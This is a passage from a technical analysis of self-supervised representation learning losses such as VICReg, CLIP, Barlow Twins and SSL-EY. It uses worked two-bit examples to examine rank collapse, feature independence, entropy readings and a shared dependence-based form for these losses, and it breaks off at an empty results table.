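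The example also shows that the lowest loss can stay the same when the mutual information between X and Z rises. If z2 matched x2 with probability 0.91 instead of 0.75, the mutual information would rise from 0.902 to 1.28 bits. The lowest loss under the equations would remain exactly 12, and the encoders that reach it would still ignore the second bit.

### How close two correlations must be

When does a second feature beat a duplicate of the first? Let f_1 and f_2 be the top two canonical functions, and consider a pair of coordinates with standard deviations m_1 and m_2, neither above 1. Let coordinate j make an angle θ_j with f_1, so that it is proportional to cos θ_j f_1 + sin θ_j f_2. Compared with placing both coordinates on f_1, tilting them has two effects:

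    extra disagreement  = 2λ (σ_1 - σ_2) ( m_1² sin²θ_1 + m_2² sin²θ_2 )
    covariance saving   = 2ν m_1² m_2² sin²(θ_1 - θ_2)

Since sin²(θ_1 - θ_2) is at most 2 (sin²θ_1 + sin²θ_2), and neither standard deviation exceeds 1, the saving is at most 4ν times the bracket in the first line. No tilt can lower the loss if

    σ_1 - σ_2 ≥ 2ν/λ

At the published weights, this threshold is 0.08 under the equations and 0.16 under the pseudocode, which effectively halves λ at width 2. The gap in the two-bit example is 0.4, far above both. With λ at 25, the covariance weight ν would have to exceed 5 under the equations, or 2.5 under the pseudocode, for any code that uses the second bit to have the lowest loss.

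Below the threshold, the second feature enters gradually. If both coordinates have variance 1 and tilt away from the first feature by equal and opposite angles, the loss is lowest when their correlation c is λ (σ_1 - σ_2) / (2ν). For canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.86, c is 0.5. Under the equations, this mixed code has a loss of 11.5, compared with 12 for either copying the first feature into both coordinates or giving each feature its own coordinate. VICReg's optimal coordinates are therefore uncorrelated only when the two canonical correlations are equal.

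Chapman and colleagues separately prove that rank loss occurs for a wide range of weights. At width 2, and in the notation used here, their printed condition is ν < λ (σ_1 - σ_2) q², where q is a lower bound on the standard deviation of any optimal coordinate. One step of the proof counts the extra disagreement twice, so the proof establishes only the stricter condition 2ν < λ (σ_1 - σ_2) q². Neither version covers the two-bit example, for which q is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.625. The argument above does not need q, because when a coordinate has a small standard deviation, losing rank removes less covariance penalty but also adds less disagreement. Their broader conclusion that VICReg may lose rank even in a very simple linear setting still holds.

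### What changes in a wide expander

Two coordinates make duplication unusually cheap. VICReg's expander has 8,192, and there the effect depends heavily on which version of the loss one follows.

Under the pseudocode, the size of the agreement term does not grow with the number of coordinates. The cost of repetition does: a branch that repeats one function in all d coordinates pays ν (d - 1) in covariance. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1, and let p_k be the share of the total variance that goes to the k-th canonical function. The covariance penalty for each branch is then at least ν (d Σ_k p_k² - 1), a value that a suitable mixing matrix can attain, and minimising the loss gives

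    p_k = λ (σ_k - τ) / (2νd)   if σ_k > τ,   and 0 otherwise

where τ is whatever cut-off makes the shares add up to 1. Functions with correlations below τ drop out of the embedding, and stronger functions take up the space. The amounts by which the surviving correlations exceed τ must add up to 2νd/λ. That total is 0.16 at width 2, so only functions very close to the best one survive. At width 8,192 it is about 655, which leaves room for many.

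The canonical correlations of image crops are unknown, but a hypothetical case indicates the scale. If the top 8,192 correlations fell evenly from 1 to 0, the optimum would keep the roughly 3,300 functions with correlations above 0.6. The embedding would have far fewer than 8,192 dimensions, but this reduction would be much less severe than the collapse at width 2. The calculation assumes exact covariances. In a batch of 2,048 images, sampling noise alone adds about 4 to the covariance term of each branch, even when the coordinates are truly uncorrelated.

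The same hypothetical case suggests that the retained rank may matter little for later accuracy. The optimum would keep 89% of the functions with λ and μ both at 5, and 28% with both at 50. Bardes and colleagues found accuracies of 68.1% and 68.3% at those settings. However, these accuracies come from the layer below the expander, so they may be weak evidence about the rank of the embedding itself.

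Under equations 1 to 6, a wider embedding makes collapse more likely, because the agreement term sums over coordinates while the variance term averages over them. With ε at its published value and a width of 8,192, a coordinate of variance s lowers the variance term by at most 0.305 s, and its disagreement adds 50 (1 - σ) s to the loss. Constant outputs therefore give the lowest loss unless some canonical correlation exceeds 0.994. In the two-bit example, a literal implementation of these equations at that width would collapse completely. Since VICReg trains successfully at the published weights, the pseudocode is the more plausible guide to what its expander learns.

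Nonlinear features also soften the effect. The only varying functions of a plus-or-minus-one bit are its multiples, up to an added constant, so once the first bit is in the embedding, the next best function has a correlation of only 0.5. Continuous variables have more distinct functions. If two jointly Gaussian variables have correlation 0.99, suitable polynomials of increasing degree give mutually uncorrelated features whose correlations between the two branches are 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on. VICReg can fill its coordinates with these instead of exact duplicates, which keeps the rank up. But this may not help the embedding include a second, independent variable. If that variable had correlation 0.9, ten functions of the first variable would rank ahead of it.

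### VICReg as a spectral embedding

Balestriero and LeCun reach a related result by treating the training set as a graph like that of HaoChen and colleagues, with an edge between any two copies of the same image. Let G be the matrix of edges, D the diagonal matrix that counts the edges at each node, and L = D - G the graph Laplacian. If the rows z_i of a matrix Z hold the embeddings of all the copies, then

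    Σ_ij G_ij ‖z_i - z_j‖² = 2 tr( Z^T L Z )

The left-hand side is the invariance term up to a constant factor. The right-hand side is the Dirichlet energy of the embedding, which is small when the embedding changes little along the edges.

Balestriero and LeCun first consider VICReg with the variance and covariance penalties held at exactly zero. It then solves the same problem as Laplacian eigenmaps, a classical method that represents a graph's nodes by the smoothest non-constant functions on the graph. If the nodes are all possible copies and each edge is weighted by the probability of drawing that pair, the energy of the k-th smoothest function is proportional to 1 - σ_k. The smoothest functions are therefore the top canonical functions, so this strict version of VICReg solves the constrained problem of Michaeli and colleagues, which rules out the duplicate in the two-bit example.

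They also derive the best embedding in closed form for a softer version. They replace the variance term with the squared distance of each variance from 1 and give it the same weight, w, as the covariance term. The two terms together then measure the squared distance between the covariance matrix and the identity, and the k-th canonical function receives the variance

    1 - (λ/w) (1 - σ_k)

if this is positive and k is at most d. Here each function keeps or loses its place on its own merits, without competition from duplicates. With λ = w, the two bits receive variances of 0.9 and 0.5. The second bit disappears only when λ/w reaches 2.

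Balestriero and LeCun raised the weight on agreement in a small experiment with 256 samples, 32 coordinates and a graph matrix of rank 8. The optimal embedding had rank 32 at small weights and rank 8, the same as the graph matrix, at large ones. For a range of weights in between, it had full rank and could still solve the classification task that the graph defined.

The closed form does not cover the published VICReg, which weights variance 25 times as heavily as covariance. When the weights are equal, the loss fully penalises an embedding for any missing direction. The published loss mainly penalises coordinates that vary too little, and a coordinate that duplicates another can vary as much as any other. Chapman and colleagues similarly object that the earlier analysis applies to only some of VICReg's possible weights and does not discuss the rank of the solution.

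On a finite training set, the closed form also does not determine which functions the network learns. With M images and two copies of each, any function that gives both copies of an image the same value has zero energy, and there are M - 1 independent non-constant functions of this kind. The choice among them therefore depends on the architecture and the training process. HaoChen and colleagues faced the same problem with their own graph.

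Linear encoders can represent far fewer functions, and the graph does constrain the solution. Balestriero and LeCun show that strict VICReg then takes the top eigenvectors of (X^T L X)^-1 X^T G X, where the rows of X are now the inputs. For paired copies, a canonical correlation σ corresponds to the eigenvalue σ/(1 - σ), which rises with σ, so these eigenvectors span the same subspace that Chapman and colleagues find. If the edges join all images of the same class instead, the solution becomes linear discriminant analysis, a classical supervised method that separates classes relative to the spread within them.

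### A loss that keeps the second feature

Chapman and colleagues propose a replacement for VICReg that rewards canonical correlations without the risk of duplication. They call it SSL-EY, after the Eckart-Young theorem:

    L_EY = -4 tr(S_AB) + ‖ S_AA + S_BB ‖²

The double bars denote the sum of squared entries, so the loss penalises variances and covariances equally and has no weights to tune. For linear encoders its minimum is -(σ_1² + ... + σ_d²). When both branches have the same covariance matrix, the loss equals the covariance objective L_2 up to a change of scale, so in the two-bit example it is also lower for encoders that keep both bits.

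SSL-EY also has a stronger theoretical guarantee than VICReg. With linear encoders, every local minimum of its loss is global. With a deep network that ends in a linear layer, the loss at any local optimum equals minus the sum of squared canonical correlations between the two outputs. The result for VICReg holds only at a global optimum.

Chapman and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 60,000 small images each, with 10 and 100 classes. They trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs with batches of 256 and a projector that outputs 2,048 numbers, then fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of the layer below the projector.

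| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 91.68% | 68.56% |
| SSL-EY | 91.43% | 67.52% |
| SSL-EY without projector | 90.98% | 65.21% |

SSL-EY came close to VICReg but did not beat it, and Barlow Twins scored higher than both. The comparison slightly favours VICReg, because SSL-EY ran with settings tuned for Barlow Twins, while VICReg ran with settings that earlier work had tuned for it. The training code also departs from the theory, in which an unbiased estimate of the penalty needs two independent batches. The code instead squares the covariance of a single batch, and with 2,048 coordinates and only 256 images, sampling noise makes the penalty much too large.

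In another test, Chapman and colleagues shrank the projector's output from 2,048 numbers to 64, and SSL-EY kept its accuracy better than VICReg and Barlow Twins. This would be expected if VICReg fills a narrow embedding with near-duplicates, since under the pseudocode the room for weaker functions shrinks in proportion to the width. But the test measured accuracy, not rank, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

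## What dependence does VICReg remove inside each branch?

The canonical-correlation result treats VICReg's variance and covariance terms only as limits on how each embedding spreads. Two other theories give these terms a larger role. Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*, argue that the two terms, combined with the expander, make the features users keep pairwise independent. Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, read the terms as maximising the entropy of the embedding, which is one part of mutual information. Both theories have to show that the terms do more than bring covariance to zero.

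### Uncorrelated coordinates can share information

In the two-bit example, take the code that copies both bits and rotate it by 45 degrees:

    u = (x1 + x2) / √2,   v = (x1 - x2) / √2

The pair (u, v) takes four equally likely values: (√2, 0), (-√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, -√2). Each coordinate has variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms are both zero, as they are for (x1, x2). But exactly one of u and v is always zero, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit, compared with 0 bits between x1 and x2. Rotating the other branch in the same way leaves the distances between A and B unchanged, so the total loss is 30 for both codes under the published equations.

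The difference appears in nonlinear functions. The squares u² = 1 + x1 x2 and v² = 1 - x1 x2 have covariance -1. The squares of x1 and x2 are constant, so their covariance is 0. If an expander output each coordinate together with its square, VICReg's covariance term would penalise the dependent pair (u, v) but not the independent pair (x1, x2).

### How the expander could pass the penalty back

Mialon and colleagues generalise this to expanders with random weights:

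1. Suppose the expander applies a set of nonlinear functions to each feature separately. The squared covariances between the functions of one feature and the functions of another add up to the HSIC of the two features, with a kernel that the functions define. With the functions t and t², HSIC is 1 for u and v and 0 for x1 and x2.
2. A random linear layer mixes the features. If it is wide, its weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, and decorrelating its outputs roughly decorrelates its inputs.
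3. A random multilayer network alternates the two kinds of layer. Working backwards, pairwise independence at the output of each layer should imply pairwise independence at its input, all the way down to the features that users keep.

The covariance term equals the total HSIC only with one function per feature. With several, it also includes covariances between functions of the same feature, so it is an upper bound on the total HSIC. But a single function is not enough to detect every kind of dependence. Mialon and colleagues get a richer kernel by combining many ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs) with random shifts and scales.

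The backward argument, from independent outputs to independent inputs, is weaker. A linear layer that rotates (u, v) by 45 degrees outputs two independent bits although u and v are dependent. Mialon and colleagues cite a theorem from independent component analysis, which assumes that the inputs are mixtures of independent sources, but nothing guarantees this for an encoder's features. In some runs they drew new random weights at every step, which stops the encoder from adapting to one rotation. But a random layer that favours no direction still treats (u, v) and (x1, x2) alike on average, because one pair is a rotation of the other.

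Pairwise independence also does not imply full independence. Any two of the coordinates x1, x2 and x1 x2 are independent, yet any two determine the third. A penalty on pairs of coordinates cannot detect this redundancy.

### Dependence measured on ImageNet

Mialon and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders for 100 epochs with several methods. Testing all pairs of the 2,048 features takes too much computation, so they averaged HSIC over pairs within groups of ten. This average fell during training with VICReg, Barlow Twins and SimCLR. At the end it was 0.39 for VICReg, 0.40 for SimCLR, which has no covariance term, and 0.30 for Barlow Twins. A network trained with labels had the lowest value, 0.20.

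These differences are hard to interpret, since what appears to be the same VICReg network has an HSIC of 0.30 in another of the paper's comparisons. For every method, between 33% and 38% of pairs passed a test for independence. The test's reported level is 0.5, at which half of all truly independent pairs would fail. A related measure of mutual independence fell early in training and then stopped improving for every method, though it reached lower values for VICReg and Barlow Twins than for the others.

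Their experiments with different expanders are more informative:

| Expander (8,192 units wide) | Mean pairwise HSIC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 48.6% |
| Random, one layer, redrawn each step | 0.06 | 50.9% |
| Random, three layers, redrawn each step | 0.56 | 52.8% |
| Learned, one layer | 0.17 | 58.4% |
| Learned, three layers | 0.30 | 68.4% |
| Learned, three layers, no batch normalisation | 0.22 | 68.1% |

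One random layer nearly removed pairwise dependence, as the theory predicts. Three random layers left more dependence than no expander, which contradicts the backward argument. The theorem does not cover the learned expanders used in practice. Mialon and colleagues conjecture that training changes a wide expander so little that it still behaves like a random one. In line with this, widening a learned expander from 512 to 8,192 units lowered HSIC from 0.42 to 0.31 and raised accuracy from 63.5% to 68.4%. Raising the weight on the covariance term from 2 to 12 had no consistent effect on HSIC.

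Feature independence does not explain accuracy. The random one-layer expander produced the most independent features in the table, but its accuracy was almost 18 points lower than the learned three-layer expander's. Mialon and colleagues conclude that the expander needs training to satisfy the agreement term but not to decorrelate features.

### Recovering mixed signals

Independent component analysis provides a cleaner test, because the right answer is known. Several independent signals, such as voices, are mixed linearly, and the task is to recover them from the mixtures. Mialon and colleagues trained a linear encoder with only the variance and covariance penalties, applied after a random nonlinear expander that they redrew at every step. They scored each method by the correlation between true and recovered signals:

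| Method | Linear mixture, synthetic | Linear mixture, audio | Nonlinear mixture, synthetic | Nonlinear mixture, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelation only | 0.807 | 0.988 | 0.798 | 0.905 |
| Variance and covariance penalties after a random expander | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.847 | 0.871 |
| FastICA, a standard method | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.899 |
| Anica, a neural method | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.993 |

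On linear mixtures, decorrelation determines the signals only up to a rotation, so it cannot distinguish (u, v) from (x1, x2). Adding the random expander resolved this ambiguity. Its weights came from a uniform distribution, which favours some directions, and this may be how the penalty selected the right rotation.

In the nonlinear mixtures, each mixed signal was also passed through a nonlinear function. Pairwise independence is not enough to undo this, and the method failed. It also failed on linear mixtures when the expander was learned, because the expander could then satisfy the penalties without the encoder separating the signals.

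### Kernels applied to the embedding

*Kernel VICReg for Self-Supervised Learning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (Sepanj, Ghojogh and colleagues, 2025) rewrites all three VICReg terms with kernels instead of relying on the expander for nonlinearity. Its variance term pushes the eigenvalues of the batch's kernel matrix, which has one row and column per image, above a minimum. Repeating a coordinate leaves more eigenvalues at zero, so this term penalises the repetition, whereas VICReg's own variance term does not.

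VICReg's covariance term adds up the squared off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix, which compare different images, not different features. It is therefore almost the same as √HSIC(A, A), the penalty that Li and colleagues use in SSL-HSIC, and it limits how similar different images' embeddings can be. The VICReg paper presents the term as a way to reduce dependence among features, but it does not require the coordinates to be independent.

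Sepanj and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and fitted linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10, VICReg reached 83.4% accuracy and the best kernel reached 86.2%. A linear kernel, which detects only linear dependence, reached 86.1%, while a Gaussian kernel reached 81.1%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best kernel beat VICReg by 0.15 points. The change from coordinates to eigenvalues may explain more of the improvement than the nonlinearity.

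### Reading the penalties as entropy

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues start from the identity I(A; Z) = H(A) - H(A|Z). The entropy H(A) measures how widely the embedding A spreads, and H(A|Z) measures how uncertain A remains once Z is known. For continuous vectors these are differential entropies, which can be negative.

The agreement term bounds the conditional entropy. Any model of A given Z, right or wrong, gives an upper bound on H(A|Z). If the model is a Gaussian centred on B with variance 1 in every direction, then

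    I(A; Z) ≥ H(A) - ½ E‖A - B‖² - (d/2) log 2π

Since this model uses Z only through B, the right-hand side is also a lower bound on I(A; B). The squared distance is VICReg's invariance term. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues print a different formula because they surround each embedding with a Gaussian cloud. Averaging the squared distance over the clouds adds the clouds' variances to it, but the paper's appendix replaces these variances with log-determinants. The printed bound then grows without limit as the clouds shrink, even if the two views share only which of N images they came from, so that the true mutual information is at most log N.

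We still need a formula for H(A). A Gaussian with covariance matrix S_AA has entropy ½ log det S_AA + (d/2) log 2πe, the highest of any distribution with that covariance. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues use this log-determinant in place of H(A), but point out that raising an upper bound on entropy need not raise the entropy. After this substitution, the result is also no longer a lower bound on mutual information.

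The gap can be large. If both bits are copied with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, H(A) is about -0.55 bits, while the Gaussian formula gives about 4.1 bits.

The covariance term then approximates the log-determinant. When every variance is 1 and the correlations are small,

    log det S_AA ≈ -½ Σ_{i≠j} (S_AA)_ij²

which is VICReg's covariance penalty up to a constant factor. The approximation fails when correlations are strong. If both coordinates repeat the first bit, the determinant is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, but VICReg charges only 1 per branch. With the log-determinant itself in the bound, the best shared encoder of width 2 keeps both bits, with variances of 5 and 1. VICReg's preference for the repeated bit therefore comes from this approximation, not from the idea of maximising entropy. There is a practical reason for approximating, since a batch of 2,048 images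 cannot fill 8,192 dimensions and its determinant is always 0.

The variance term is a looser substitute because entropy keeps increasing with the logarithm of each variance, whereas VICReg stops rewarding a coordinate's spread once its standard deviation reaches 1.

### What happens when the encoders are deterministic

A trained encoder adds no noise, so X determines A. For continuous features, H(A|X) is then minus infinity and I(A; X) is infinite. To avoid this, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues place the randomness in the data, treating each image as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud. A ReLU network is linear on small regions, so a small enough cloud stays Gaussian as it passes through.

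They checked the Gaussian assumption by drawing 512 noisy copies of each test image and testing whether the features were normally distributed. The test did not reject normality at low noise, but the features departed from it at higher noise. This supports the assumption for tiny perturbations, but VICReg's crops and recolouring change an image far more.

We do not need this device for the information between the two views. In the two-bit example, both differential entropies are minus infinity because A takes only four values. Adding slight noise to A makes both finite, and their difference is again 0.902 bits. Halving the noise lowers each entropy by 2 bits and leaves the difference unchanged. We can therefore learn little about dependence from H(A) alone.

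VICReg's expander is deterministic and computes 8,192 outputs from 2,048 features, so without added noise the embedding fills at most 2,048 dimensions of its space. H(A) is then minus infinity and the lower bound is uninformative, even though the covariance matrix may have full rank and a finite log-determinant.

The entropy reading has still helped researchers find better losses. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues replaced VICReg's penalties with two more careful entropy estimators, one based on a log-determinant and one on distances between pairs of embeddings. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.3% with the first and 90.4% with the second. On Tiny-ImageNet with a vision transformer, it rose from 52.1% to 54.9% and 53.7%. They expected the second estimator to do better because it is a true lower bound on entropy, but it did so only on CIFAR-10. They did not test larger datasets.

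### Making the embedding Gaussian

If a vector is Gaussian, zero covariance between its coordinates implies that they are jointly independent, not just pairwise independent. The log-determinant formula is also exact in this case. SIGReg, the Gaussian penalty that Balestriero and LeCun use in *LeJEPA*, would therefore remove both gaps if it reached its target.

SIGReg projects the batch onto random directions and compares the characteristic function of each projection, the average of exp(i t s) over the projected values s, with that of a standard Gaussian. If the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches. Balestriero and LeCun show what covariance misses with an X-shaped cloud of points whose two coordinates are uncorrelated and each standard Gaussian. VICReg's penalties would be zero for this cloud, but projecting it along one arm of the X sends half the points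 to zero, which SIGReg detects.

The argument for SIGReg's Gaussian target concerns later tasks that are unknown during training. For linear classifiers, it requires only equal variance in every direction, which VICReg's penalties already encourage. The Gaussian shape follows from a separate argument about nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers. SIGReg has a single weight to tune, and its computation grows linearly with the width of the embedding, while the computation for a covariance matrix grows with the square of the width.

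With realistic batch sizes, SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 256 embeddings that filled only 32 of 64 dimensions, and 90% of these batches passed SIGReg's test for Gaussianity. Larger batches helped, but more projections did not. After training on Tiny-ImageNet, the embeddings had about 40 effective dimensions out of 64.

In *VISReg*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) identify another weakness: SIGReg's gradient fades as the embedding collapses. They control each coordinate's standard deviation separately, as VICReg does, and use random projections only to match the Gaussian shape. They report the clearest gains on datasets with rare classes or little variety. In Das and Chaudhari's comparison on ImageNet itself, both methods reach 75.6% accuracy with a large vision model trained for 100 epochs.

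Full independence may not be desirable. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a vector is independent of its direction. Das and Chaudhari penalised departures from this Gaussian in length, direction and the independence of the two, and reached 79.98% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 78.92% for SIGReg. Dropping the independence penalty raised accuracy to 81.00%, although length and direction became much more dependent. They trace this to the agreement term, which is smaller when ambiguous images, whose views disagree most, have shorter vectors.

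## Can one dependence objective cover both CLIP and VICReg?

CLIP and VICReg share a formula, but it is weaker than the one Mehta and Harchaoui try to fit to these and two related losses in an appendix to their paper. CLIP and VICReg both reward covariance between matching coordinates of A and B, and add a penalty that depends only on how each branch's embeddings are distributed. These penalties differ so much that the two losses can have different best encoders.

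### From the mean square contingency to a formula for losses

Mehta and Harchaoui start from the normalised cross-covariance operator. This is the normalised version of HSIC's covariance between features, whose squared size equals the mean square contingency C when the kernels are rich enough and C is finite. For a finite list of features it is a matrix:

    T = S_AA^(-1/2) S_AB S_BB^(-1/2)

The singular values of T are the canonical correlations between the two lists. In the two-bit example, with x1, x2 and x1 x2 on one side and their counterparts on the other, T is diagonal with entries 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45.

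Mehta and Harchaoui then connect C to the nonlinear version of CCA, whose maximum for d pairs of functions is σ_1 + ... + σ_d:

1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of d numbers is at most the square root of d times the sum of their squares.
2. The squares of the top d correlations add up to C minus the squares of the rest.

Together these steps give

    σ_1 + ... + σ_d ≤ sqrt( d (C - Σ_{k>d} σ_k²) )

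In the two-bit example with d = 2, the left-hand side is 1.4 and the right-hand side is √(2 × 1.06) ≈ 1.456. The two sides are equal only when the top d correlations are equal.

The bound is looser than Mehta and Harchaoui suggest. They write that the quantity approaches the contingency as d grows, up to a factor of d. But at d = 8 in the example, the sum of correlations stays at 1.85, because only three correlations are non-zero, while the bound has risen to 3.18. The sum and the contingency can also rank datasets differently. Two links with correlations 0.9 and 0.1 have a top-two sum of 1.0 and a contingency of 0.83, whereas two links with correlations of 0.55 have a larger sum, 1.1, but a smaller contingency, 0.70.

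In practice, losses replace the exact constraint on variance with a penalty. Mehta and Harchaoui therefore propose this common form:

    L = -tr(S_AB) + κ Σ_{i≠j} (S_AB)_ij² + V(alpha, beta)

The first term rewards covariance between matching coordinates, the second penalises covariance between different coordinates of the two branches, and V regularises variance. The weight κ may be zero.

Since V can be any function of the encoders, any loss can be written in this form by setting κ to zero and letting V be the loss plus tr(S_AB). The form is informative only if V is unaffected by how the embeddings are paired. Otherwise, V can include part of the reward or penalty for dependence.

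### Barlow Twins

Barlow Twins comes closest to the proposed form. Its loss uses the cross-correlation matrix R, which is S_AB after rescaling every coordinate to variance 1:

    L_BT = Σ_j (1 - R_jj)² + κ Σ_{i≠j} R_ij²

Mehta and Harchaoui halve the first sum. Expanding ½(1 - R_jj)² then gives -R_jj + ½R_jj² + ½, so the loss rewards a larger trace and penalises the off-diagonal entries, as the form requires. They put the remaining ½R_jj² into V, although it depends on the pairing.

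They also require S_AA and S_BB to equal the identity matrix. This is stricter than Barlow Twins, which fixes the variance of each coordinate but lets coordinates within a branch correlate. In the two-bit example, L_BT is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 for copying both bits and 0.02 + 1.62κ for repeating the first bit. Repetition therefore has the lower loss when κ is below about 0.15, but the identity constraint forbids it.

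Balestriero and LeCun rely on the same strict constraint when they prove that Barlow Twins with a linear network solves CCA. They add that the two branches can share weights when the pairing is symmetric, but the earlier example with swapped coordinates showed that symmetry alone is not enough.

### VICReg, the spectral loss and CLIP

Mehta and Harchaoui attribute their variant of VICReg, which penalises the off-diagonal entries of S_AB, to equation 1 of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues. That equation contains a single covariance matrix C, computed from both batches together, with one row and one column per embedding coordinate. The square roots of its diagonal entries serve as standard deviations, so C can't be a cross-covariance, whose diagonal can be negative. C is therefore the covariance of the pooled embeddings, which equals the average of S_AA and S_BB if the two branches have the same mean.

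Pooling differs slightly from the original loss of Bardes and colleagues, which penalises each branch separately. If two coordinates have covariance 0.5 in one branch and -0.5 in the other, pooling cancels them and removes the penalty. The two versions agree when the branches share an encoder and their views are produced in the same way.

Penalising S_AB changes the loss more. Suppose A = (u, u) and B = (w, w), where u and w are independent and have variance 1. Each branch is completely redundant, so VICReg's covariance term equals 1 for each. The variant's penalty is zero because S_AB is zero. It penalises only redundancy that the branches share. Mehta and Harchaoui's simulation trained with the published VICReg loss, so it does not test the variant. The published loss fits their form with κ = 0 and both within-branch penalties inside V.

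In the spectral contrastive loss, they confuse two kinds of off-diagonal entry. The loss squares the similarity a_i·b_j for examples i and j that are not partners. These numbers are the off-diagonal entries of a table with one row per image and one column per caption. Mehta and Harchaoui replace them with the off-diagonal entries of S_AB, a table with one row and one column per coordinate. The correct expected value is

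    E_ind[ (a·b)² ] = tr( E[a a^T] E[b b^T] )

For the code (x1, x2), both second-moment matrices are the identity and the trace is 2. The off-diagonal entries of S_AB are all 0.

The substitution removes the only term that limits the size of the embeddings. Multiplying the code by t changes the trace reward to 1.4t². The rewritten loss has no term to offset this reward, so larger embeddings always lower the loss. In the true loss, the squared similarities add 2t⁴, which keeps the embeddings from growing without limit.

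In CLIP's loss, the average inside the logarithm must be over captions drawn independently of the image, as in the earlier expansion. Mehta and Harchaoui instead write an average conditional on the image under the joint distribution, which is an average over the image's true captions. Taken literally, this loss could never fall below zero, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. Constant encoders would reach zero, so full collapse would be optimal.

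The final formula contains the correct trace term, but deriving it requires independent captions in the preceding step. The variance terms also need to be corrected to use independent captions. For the code (x1, x2), the score has a variance of 0.94 over an image's true captions and 2 over independent ones.

### The form that survives

The following statement holds for both CLIP and VICReg, after dividing each loss by a constant factor:

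    L = -E_pair[ a·b ] + R

Here R depends on the marginal distributions of A and B, but not on which a goes with which b. This form does not need a weak-dependence approximation, although CLIP's loss takes it only when the batch is large. The table gives the penalties for four losses, omitting constants such as log N.

| Loss | Factor removed | Penalty R |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1 | ½ E_a[ log E_b[ exp(a·b) ] ] + ½ E_b[ log E_a[ exp(a·b) ] ], with a and b independent |
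| Spectral contrastive loss | 2 | ½ E_ind[ (a·b)² ] |
| VICReg | 2λ | ½ E‖a‖² + ½ E‖b‖² + (variance and covariance terms) / 2λ |
| SSL-EY (centred embeddings) | 4 | ¼ ‖S_AA + S_BB‖² |

Shuffling the pairs leaves R unchanged and removes the covariance between the branches, so it raises each loss by exactly tr(S_AB). At CLIP's optimum in the two-bit example, the loss rises by 1.60 nats, from 9.77 to 11.37 at CLIP's batch size. For VICReg with both bits copied, it rises by 70, or 2λ × 1.4, from 30 to 100.

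The trace also gives a lower bound on dependence between the embeddings. Let a and b be centred. The conversion rule between true and independent pairs gives tr(S_AB) = E_ind[(r - 1) a·b], where r is the density ratio of the embeddings. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to this product yields

    C(A; B) ≥ tr(S_AB)² / tr( S_AA S_BB )

provided that the trace is positive. If both branches have uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, the denominator is d, and the result is a version of Mehta and Harchaoui's bound that applies to the embeddings. Copying both bits guarantees a contingency of at least 1.96/2 = 0.98, and the true value is 1.2625. Repeating the first bit guarantees 3.24/4 = 0.81, which is exact.

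A lower loss therefore need not mean a higher guarantee. VICReg's loss is lower for the repeated bit, which has the lower guarantee, while CLIP's penalty leads to an embedding that keeps both bits. The common form does not specify R, which determines the dependence the encoders keep.

Two related losses, Barlow Twins and SigLIP, do not fit the form. The Barlow Twins penalty depends on the pairing because it squares entries of the cross-correlation matrix. SigLIP's sigmoid loss contains the average of log(1 + exp(s)) over true pairs, which also depends on the pairing.

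### Comparing examples or comparing coordinates

Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, connect the two families through an exact identity. Put the embeddings of N examples into a table with d columns, one for each coordinate. A contrastive method penalises similarity between rows, that is, between different examples. VICReg's covariance term penalises similarity between columns, that is, between different coordinates. Let Q_rows be the sum of squared inner products between different rows and Q_columns the same sum for columns. Then

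    Q_columns + Σ_k ‖column k‖⁴ = Q_rows + Σ_i ‖row i‖⁴

To prove the identity, let M be the table. Then M M^T contains all inner products between rows, and M^T M contains all those between columns. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so their squared entries have the same sum. Separating the diagonal entries from the off-diagonal ones in each sum gives the identity.

In the two-bit example, let the rows be the four possible inputs. The code (x1, x2) has Q_rows = 16 and Q_columns = 0, and the code (x1, x1), which repeats the first bit, has Q_rows = 48 and Q_columns = 32. Both codes have the same row lengths and the same column lengths, so Q_rows exceeds Q_columns by 16 for each, and the two criteria rank the codes identically.

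This equivalence requires fixed lengths for both rows and columns. Garrido and colleagues state it for rows and columns of length 1, but that is possible only when N = d, because the squared entries of the table must add up to both N and d. When N ≠ d, rows of length 1 require columns of squared length N/d. If only the rows or only the columns are normalised, the identity still bounds the gap between the criteria. Garrido and colleagues also use the identity to rewrite VICReg's loss exactly as a contrastive loss plus a correction for the lengths.

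The identity applies to a single branch, but CLIP compares images with captions. The sum of squared similarities between the two branches equals a trace involving both second-moment matrices, as in the spectral loss. This trace becomes the squared Frobenius norm of one matrix only if the branches have the same second moments.

CLIP and SimCLR also use exponentials where the identity uses squares. Garrido and colleagues argue that this matters little, because SimCLR with unlimited mismatched examples produces mismatched pairs with an average cosine of zero. The mismatched pairs measured for CLIP had an average cosine of 0.178, so the argument doesn't carry over directly.

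To test how much the choice of criterion affects accuracy, they converted VICReg into a contrastive method in steps. VICReg-exp replaces the squared covariances with a logarithm of summed exponentials. VICReg-ctr then transposes the table, so that the penalty compares examples. All models trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet:

| Method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
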